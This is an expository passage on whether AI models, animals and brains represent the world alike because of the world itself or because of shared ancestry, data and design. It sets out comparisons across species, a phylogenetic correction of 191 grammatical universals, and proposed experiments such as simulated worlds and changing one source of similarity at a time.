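If these correlations of 0.34 to 0.39 also apply to the eight families in the transfer study, the families count as roughly 2.1 to 2.4 independent cases. The true figure could be higher, because some of the correlation comes from hard questions, or lower, because facts about capitals and authors may depend more on shared text than these judgements do. If each independent case favours the world-driven explanation by a ratio of 3, as in the earlier invented example, eight independent families would give a ratio of 6,561, while 2.1 to 2.4 cases would give about 10 to 14.

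## The cases compared and the tests that would separate the explanations

Each comparison so far removed some shared sources of similarity and left others in place. These sources fall into four groups: a common ancestor, the design of a brain or network, experience or training data, and human selection (people's choices about what to record, label or reward).

| Case | Shared sources removed or reduced | Shared sources that remain | Agreement left |
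|---|---|---|---|
| Number in crows and monkeys | Recent ancestor, layered cortex, number training | Inherited cell types and perhaps circuits, layered processing | Neurons tuned to particular numbers |
| Number in honeybees and vertebrates | Recent ancestor, brain plan | Displays in which other cues vary with number | Perhaps only "more" and "less" |
| "Da" and "ta" in people, chinchillas and budgerigars | Ability to speak, experience of speech (budgerigars) | Hair cells of the inner ear | Boundaries in nearly the same places |
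| Orange and red in two species of finch | Use of the colours as a signal | Recent ancestor, similar cones | None found |
| Colours in text and photographs | Type of data | Human cones, human selection | Similar arrangements of colours |
| Objects seen by chicks and networks | Ancestor | Nearly the same views, some borrowed design | Success on roughly the same views |
| Faces in macaques reared without them | Sight of faces | Ancestor, brain plan | No normal face patches |
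| Faces in people blind from birth | Sight of faces | Ancestor, brain plan, touch | A face area in the usual place |
| Vision models and language models | Type of data | Human selection, transformer design | Broad categories, few close matches |
| Classifiers with separate training images | Individual images | Image collection, labels, design | About four-fifths of the original CKA |
| Human brains and networks trained on satellite or cell images | Everyday photographs, labels | Some borrowed design, some human selection | Less than with everyday photographs |
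| AlphaZero and chess players | Ancestor, human games | Rules, list of piece types | Many concepts, rough values of the pieces |
| Models of materials | Human senses, sometimes design | Simulation method, datasets | More similarity among accurate models |
| Language models from eight families | Developer | Public text, transformer design | One model's state often works in another |

No case removes all four kinds of source. For language models, two studies from late 2026 narrow the possibilities a little. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) used rotations to bring five models from four organisations into one space. One was a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of a text instead of using a transformer's attention. Final-layer representations from one model could be matched to their counterparts in another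 with 91% to 93% accuracy, so this agreement does not require a shared transformer design. But matching failed for mathematical and logical notation, and in the middle layers.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 56 pairings of models from different families. The researchers fitted a rotation to 6,000 words and used it to transfer the internal directions for 300 other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" has side effects, such as making "puppy" more likely. A transferred direction had much the same side effects as the receiving model's own direction, with a correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers. The result covers more models than the earlier transfer of facts, but all of these models still learned from human text.

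### How species trees differ from model histories

Biologists have better evidence than AI researchers of how closely their cases are related. Once two species stop interbreeding, they mostly evolve separately, and biologists can use DNA and fossils to draw their family tree and date its branches. An AI model can get its weights, training text and behaviour from different sources, so its history is a network instead of a tree, and developers keep much of it secret.

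AI researchers can do better experiments than biologists, though. Nobody can evolve crows again from a different ancestor, and rearing experiments change only what an animal experiences. AI researchers can retrain a small model with new data, a new design or new starting weights, although the largest models cost too much to retrain. A model's ancestors are also often still in use, so researchers can measure them directly, while biologists usually have to reconstruct an extinct ancestor from its descendants.

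Where records are missing, outputs can partly replace them. Yax and colleagues built family trees from the way models continue a text, and tested whether the distances between models could predict scores on six standard tests. They fitted a formula to all families but one and used it to predict the remaining family's scores. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average. Models with similar outputs therefore tend to have similar abilities, though two strong models could also produce similar outputs without being related.

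### What each explanation predicts

Ramidi and Scharp proposed using simulated worlds and comparing different cultures and species. The other tests below build on methods from biology, linguistics and the experiments already described.

| Test | World-driven prediction | Provenance-driven prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for descent | The pattern recurs in separate lineages | The pattern weakens or disappears |
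| Change one source and hold the others fixed | Much of the agreement survives each change | Agreement falls when the responsible source changes |
| Simulate a world whose structure is known | Models with differently distorted data still agree on the true structure | Models agree on whatever distortion their data share |
| Use non-human senses and randomly chosen scenes | Models agree about features that both senses can detect | Agreement is no higher than shared design would produce |
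| Compare errors and arbitrary conventions | Agreement is higher where the world limits the answer | Agreement is about as high where the world does not |

Researchers should choose their measure before they see the results, because neighbour scores and CKA can show different trends in the same models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they use near neighbours or the whole collection.

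### Correcting for descent in 191 rules of grammar

Linguists have the best worked example of the first test. They have proposed many universals, which are rules of the form "if a language has X, it also has Y". For example, languages that put the verb at the end of the sentence tend to have postpositions, which are like prepositions but follow the noun, as in "the house in". Such a rule might hold because having both features makes a language easier to use, or because many of the languages inherited both from one ancestor, which is Galton's problem again.

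Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed universals. They used phylogenetic regression, which estimates how strongly two features go together while allowing for relatives to be alike. For the rule about postpositions, let p_i be the probability that language i puts the verb last, and let x_i be 1 if it has postpositions and 0 if it does not. The regression has the form

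log[p_i / (1 − p_i)] = a + b·x_i + u_i + v_i + w_i

The number b measures how strongly the two features are associated. The other terms represent competing explanations for a language's word order: its ancestry (u_i), its location (v_i) and the large region of the world it belongs to (w_i).

In the model, closely related languages tend to have similar values of u. If features drift at a constant rate, the correlation between two languages' values equals the fraction of the tree's history they shared. If the tree is 10,000 years deep, two languages that split 2,000 years ago have a correlation of 0.8. Values of v are also correlated between languages that are close together on the map, because neighbours borrow from each other.

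Suppose a linguist has data on 20 languages from two families. All ten in one family put the verb last and have postpositions, and all ten in the other do neither. If the languages were independent, the chance of such a perfect match would be about 1 in 185,000. But in the regression, a separate value of u for each family can account for the whole pattern. The data are then compatible with b = 0, and the rule has little support.

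Now suppose that three languages in each family, on separate branches of the tree, changed their word order and moved their adpositions (prepositions and postpositions) to match. Ancestry alone cannot easily explain why the two features changed together six times, so the estimate of b will be positive. If the three languages in each family were instead close sisters that inherited the change, the features would have changed together only twice. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that a simple correction for family membership misses this difference, because it ignores the branches within a family and assumes that every family's languages are equally interdependent.

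Verkerk and colleagues took their grammatical data from Grambank, a database of 2,430 languages, and used an average of 1,653 in each test. Since nobody knows the true tree of the world's languages, they repeated the analysis on 100 plausible trees. They counted a universal as supported if zero fell outside the 95% credible interval for b, the range that contains b with 95% probability according to the model. Of the 191 universals, 174 passed without corrections and 89 passed with corrections for descent and geography.

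They then compared two models of change along the tree to test whether the two features in each of those 89 universals had evolved together. In the first, each feature changes at its own rate. In the second, the rate for one feature depends on the current state of the other, so the verb might move to the end more readily in a language with postpositions than in one with prepositions. A universal passed only if the data were at least about 22,000 times as probable under the second model, on nearly all of the trees. Sixty universals, or 31% of the original 191, passed both tests.

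| Type of universal | Tested | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchies, in which a rarer feature implies a more common one | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| One word order implies another | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| Word order goes with another kind of feature | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 24 | 4 (17%) |

The fall from 174 to 89 shows how much related and neighbouring languages had inflated the evidence. The further fall to 60 comes from a stricter test. A universal that failed may still be true, because when changes are rare there are few independent events from which to detect it. The result also depends somewhat on how researchers correct for descent. When Verkerk and colleagues used family labels instead of the tree, 67 of the 89 universals still passed.

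The rule about verbs and postpositions was one of the well-supported ones, and its two features repeatedly appeared together in different language families and regions. This is good evidence that the pairing arose separately, but it doesn't identify the cause. One explanation is that people process sentences more easily if the main word of each phrase comes in a consistent position. Another is that adpositions often develop from verbs. A word meaning "give" can turn into a word meaning "for", and if verbs come before their objects, the new word will come before its noun too. The second explanation doesn't require the pattern to have any advantage.

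The speakers also have a common ancestor. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, where several of the researchers work, considers such recurring patterns good evidence of how human minds process and learn language. If that is right, the correction controlled for the languages' common ancestry but not for the inductive bias that all the speakers share because they inherited a human brain.

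### The same regression for AI models

Huh and colleagues' finding that better language models agree more with vision models would suit this kind of analysis, because their language models came from only three families. For each language model i, let y_i be its neighbour score with the vision model DINOv2 and x_i its accuracy at predicting text. The regression would be

y_i = a + b·x_i + u_i + d_i + g_i + e_i

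where u_i stands for copied weights, d_i for training data, g_i for design and e_i for everything else. The researcher would need a table for each of the first three, giving how closely every pair of models is related in that respect. None of the tables has to form a tree, so the method can cope with tangled histories. Verkerk and colleagues' term for geography deals with borrowing between languages in the same way.

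If b stayed positive, better models would agree more with DINOv2 even among close relatives that differ mainly in size. If b fell to about zero, the original trend might show only that the strongest family also had the most suitable data. With three families, the answer would be uncertain, so the researcher should add families before adding models from the same ones. Even a clearly positive b would show only that capability matters, because every model in the sample learned from human text.

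Secret training data are a bigger problem. A researcher could estimate relatedness from outputs, as Yax and colleagues did, but would then mistake some genuine convergence for common descent. Prompts with many acceptable continuations would reduce this error, as they did for the family trees.

The things a model learns about can also share ancestry. Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, trained an image network to recognise more than 10,000 bird species without telling it which were related. Sun then tested the 512 numbers that the network's final layer uses to recognise each species for phylogenetic signal, the tendency of relatives to be alike. The usual measure, K, is 1 if a trait has drifted at random along the tree. For the 198 species with a dated tree, K was 0.415, lower than drift would produce but higher than in any of 999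 random shufflings of the species.

The network thus recovered some of the birds' family tree from their appearance. Common ancestry is a confound only when the observers share it. If two such networks both place sparrows near finches, the birds' common ancestry is a fact about the world that helps explain the agreement.

### Changing one source at a time

Researchers can estimate how much each source contributes by retraining models. Suppose a team trains image models with two designs on two unrelated image collections, starting each model from different random weights, and gets the following neighbour scores, which are invented for this example.

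| What a pair of models shares | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither design nor images | 0.30 |
| Design only | 0.45 |
| Images only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Sharing a design adds 0.15 and sharing images adds 0.10. Sharing both adds 0.30, which is 0.05 more than the sum of the two. The 0.30 that remains when neither is shared, minus whatever score chance would produce, is an upper limit on what the world explains, because both image collections could still contain the same human preferences.

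The training procedure needs the same treatment. Many models learn by pulling matching examples together and pushing all others apart. Ramidi and Scharp note that this can give the models' representations a similar overall shape. They point out that if agreement depends on such a procedure, changing the procedure should reduce the agreement. Even a small change, such as adding a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, might matter.

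Researchers who study animals have to look for comparisons that already exist in nature. They can compare close relatives that live differently, such as the two finches, and distant relatives that live alike. If a category differs between the close relatives but is shared by the distant ones, in line with how they live, it is unlikely to be simply inherited from a common ancestor.

### Worlds whose true structure is known

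With real data, researchers can rarely check whether models agree because they are right. Ramidi and Scharp therefore suggest building a virtual world and generating pictures, sounds and descriptions from it. Researchers could add noise to one kind of data or leave parts of the world out of another, then measure whether separately trained models still recover the true structure.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, ran a simple version with a world of 5,075 real cities. Small transformers learned to answer questions about the cities, such as how far apart two of them are or whether two lines between cities cross. They were given code numbers for the cities and the answers to questions, but not the coordinates. The answers to all seven types of question were calculated from the same map.

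Models trained on one type of question represented the cities very differently. A model trained on distances arranged them in thread-like strands, while one trained on angles arranged them on a sheet. Models trained on two or three types were much more alike, even when they had no type in common. Their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers Park measured. Shared questions could not have caused this agreement. Shared design could not have caused all of it, because the models trained on one type had the same design and agreed less.

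This is some of the clearest evidence that a shared world can produce agreement. But the single-task models also shared that world, so the world alone did not determine how they represented it. All the questions were geometric, which may have favoured a map as the common solution. Park also notes that a full test would need models of different designs.

The models' map was also less unified than their agreement suggests. Park took a model trained on all seven types of question and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the model learned about the new cities mainly through distances, it could not use them to answer other types of question, but it improved on all types when it learned about them through angles.

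A small change to this experiment would separate the effect of the world from the effect of the data describing it. Researchers could move all the South American cities 1,000 kilometres east in the data, then train two models on different types of question about the false map. The models would probably agree on the false positions, just as two models can learn the same false association between dogs and sofas. The researchers could then give each model a map with its own random errors. Any agreement beyond what the models' design produces would have to come from the parts of the true map that both versions preserve.

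### Senses and samples that people did not choose

Real data from other senses would test whether agreement depends on human senses. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) recommend studying smell and echolocation, the use of echoes by bats and dolphins to locate objects. They point out that echolocation, sight and touch carry very different information but can all reveal solid objects that block an animal's path.

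Researchers could put a camera and an echo recorder at randomly chosen places and times, and train a separate model on each kind of recording. Random sampling matters as much as using an unfamiliar sense, because it stops people from choosing scenes that interest them. The world-driven explanation predicts that the models will agree about the size, distance and solidity of objects but not about colour, which echoes do not carry. As with the bee photographs, artificial scenes would show how much of the agreement comes from the equipment or the models' design.

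Ramidi and Scharp also propose comparing models trained on data from different languages and cultures, and comparing models trained on human text and images with brain recordings from other primates. Agreement across cultures would rule out one local culture as the source, but not the kind of body and brain that all people share. Other primates inherited visual systems similar to ours, so more distant animals would provide a stronger test. Even then, Ramidi and Scharp note, all the evidence would come from Earth. A structure common to every species might reflect conditions here, and a being that evolved elsewhere might not share it.

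### Errors and arbitrary conventions

Some agreement between systems has no plausible source in the world they represent. Nothing about sounds requires A to come before B, so two systems that both use alphabetical order must have got it from a common source. In animals, arbitrary details of anatomy can similarly help show whether a trait was inherited from a common ancestor. Vertebrates all have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, but octopuses don't, which supports the view that vertebrate and octopus camera eyes evolved separately.

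Researchers could estimate r in the formula for the effective number of cases from choices between equally good options. Suppose ten language models have an average correlation of 0.4 in their choices between equally good words, names and examples. They then count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 2.2, independent models. If their correlation is 0.8 on questions about physical objects, the extra agreement needs another explanation, which could be the structure of the world. This estimate assumes that shared sources affect both kinds of question equally, which may be false because a body of text could contain a lot about physics and very little about names.

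Deliberate errors would test for copying more directly. Mapmakers have sometimes added fictitious streets to catch rivals who copied their maps. Similarly, researchers could add invented facts to part of a training collection and see which models later repeat them. Models that agree on real facts but not on the invented ones probably did not learn from that part of the collection, or from a model that had.

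### Agreement where ways of life overlap

Bosch and colleagues propose the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis to explain why systems agree. Under this hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its constraints, and two systems agree to the extent that their constraints overlap. These constraints include a system's sensors, goals, body, energy supply and experience, or in a network its design, training data and objective. The hypothesis extends to AI the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's concept of an *Umwelt*, an animal's surroundings as it perceives them, which depend on its senses and on what matters to it. Koepke and colleagues similarly describe their findings about vision and language models as overlapping Umwelten instead of one shared reality.

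The hypothesis opposes a strong form of the world-driven explanation, on which all capable systems approach a single best representation and any remaining differences are errors. Bosch and colleagues make three predictions that this strong form does not:

- Differences between systems should follow a pattern. Systems with similar constraints should differ from the rest in similar ways.
- Greater ability should not remove these differences. A bee with a larger brain and more data would still not represent the world as a person does.
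- Systems should form several clusters, and should move between them when their constraints change.

There is good evidence for patterned differences. Many vision networks recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on overall shape. Bosch and colleagues also cite research finding that people who had played a lot of Pokémon as children had a brain region that responded to its characters. Two related finch species with similar eyes divided the same colours differently, which also fits the hypothesis. Bosch and colleagues report that similarities in how brain regions work together follow the evolutionary relationships between species. This is less decisive, because common ancestry would produce that pattern whether or not ways of life mattered.

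A weaker world-driven explanation also allows for many differences, such as those between bees and people due to the different kinds of light they detect. But when systems can detect the same things and use them for different purposes, this explanation predicts that they will group things in largely the same way, and will do so more as they improve, whereas the Umwelt hypothesis predicts that the groupings of such systems will remain different.

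Current results are mixed. Networks that learned to name the shapes in a set of images had almost no similarity to networks that learned to name the digits in the same images, as the Umwelt hypothesis predicts. But Park's models became more alike as they learned more tasks, even when the tasks were different. Bosch and colleagues could reply that all of Park's tasks involved geometry, so the constraints overlapped. They already treat the separate evolution of light receptors as a case of constraints that overlap "on a deeper structural level". If researchers can always find such an overlap after they have found agreement, no result could refute the hypothesis.

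To avoid this, researchers would have to rate how similar many pairs of animals or models are in their senses, goals and experience before measuring how similar their representations are. A regression that corrects for descent would show whether the ratings predict agreement among systems that are not closely related. Bosch and colleagues think that today's models may agree with one another and with human brains because nearly all of them belong to one human-centred cluster, so the sample would need to include systems with very different senses and goals. If those systems also came to agree as they improved, despite their low similarity ratings, the result would favour the world-driven explanation.
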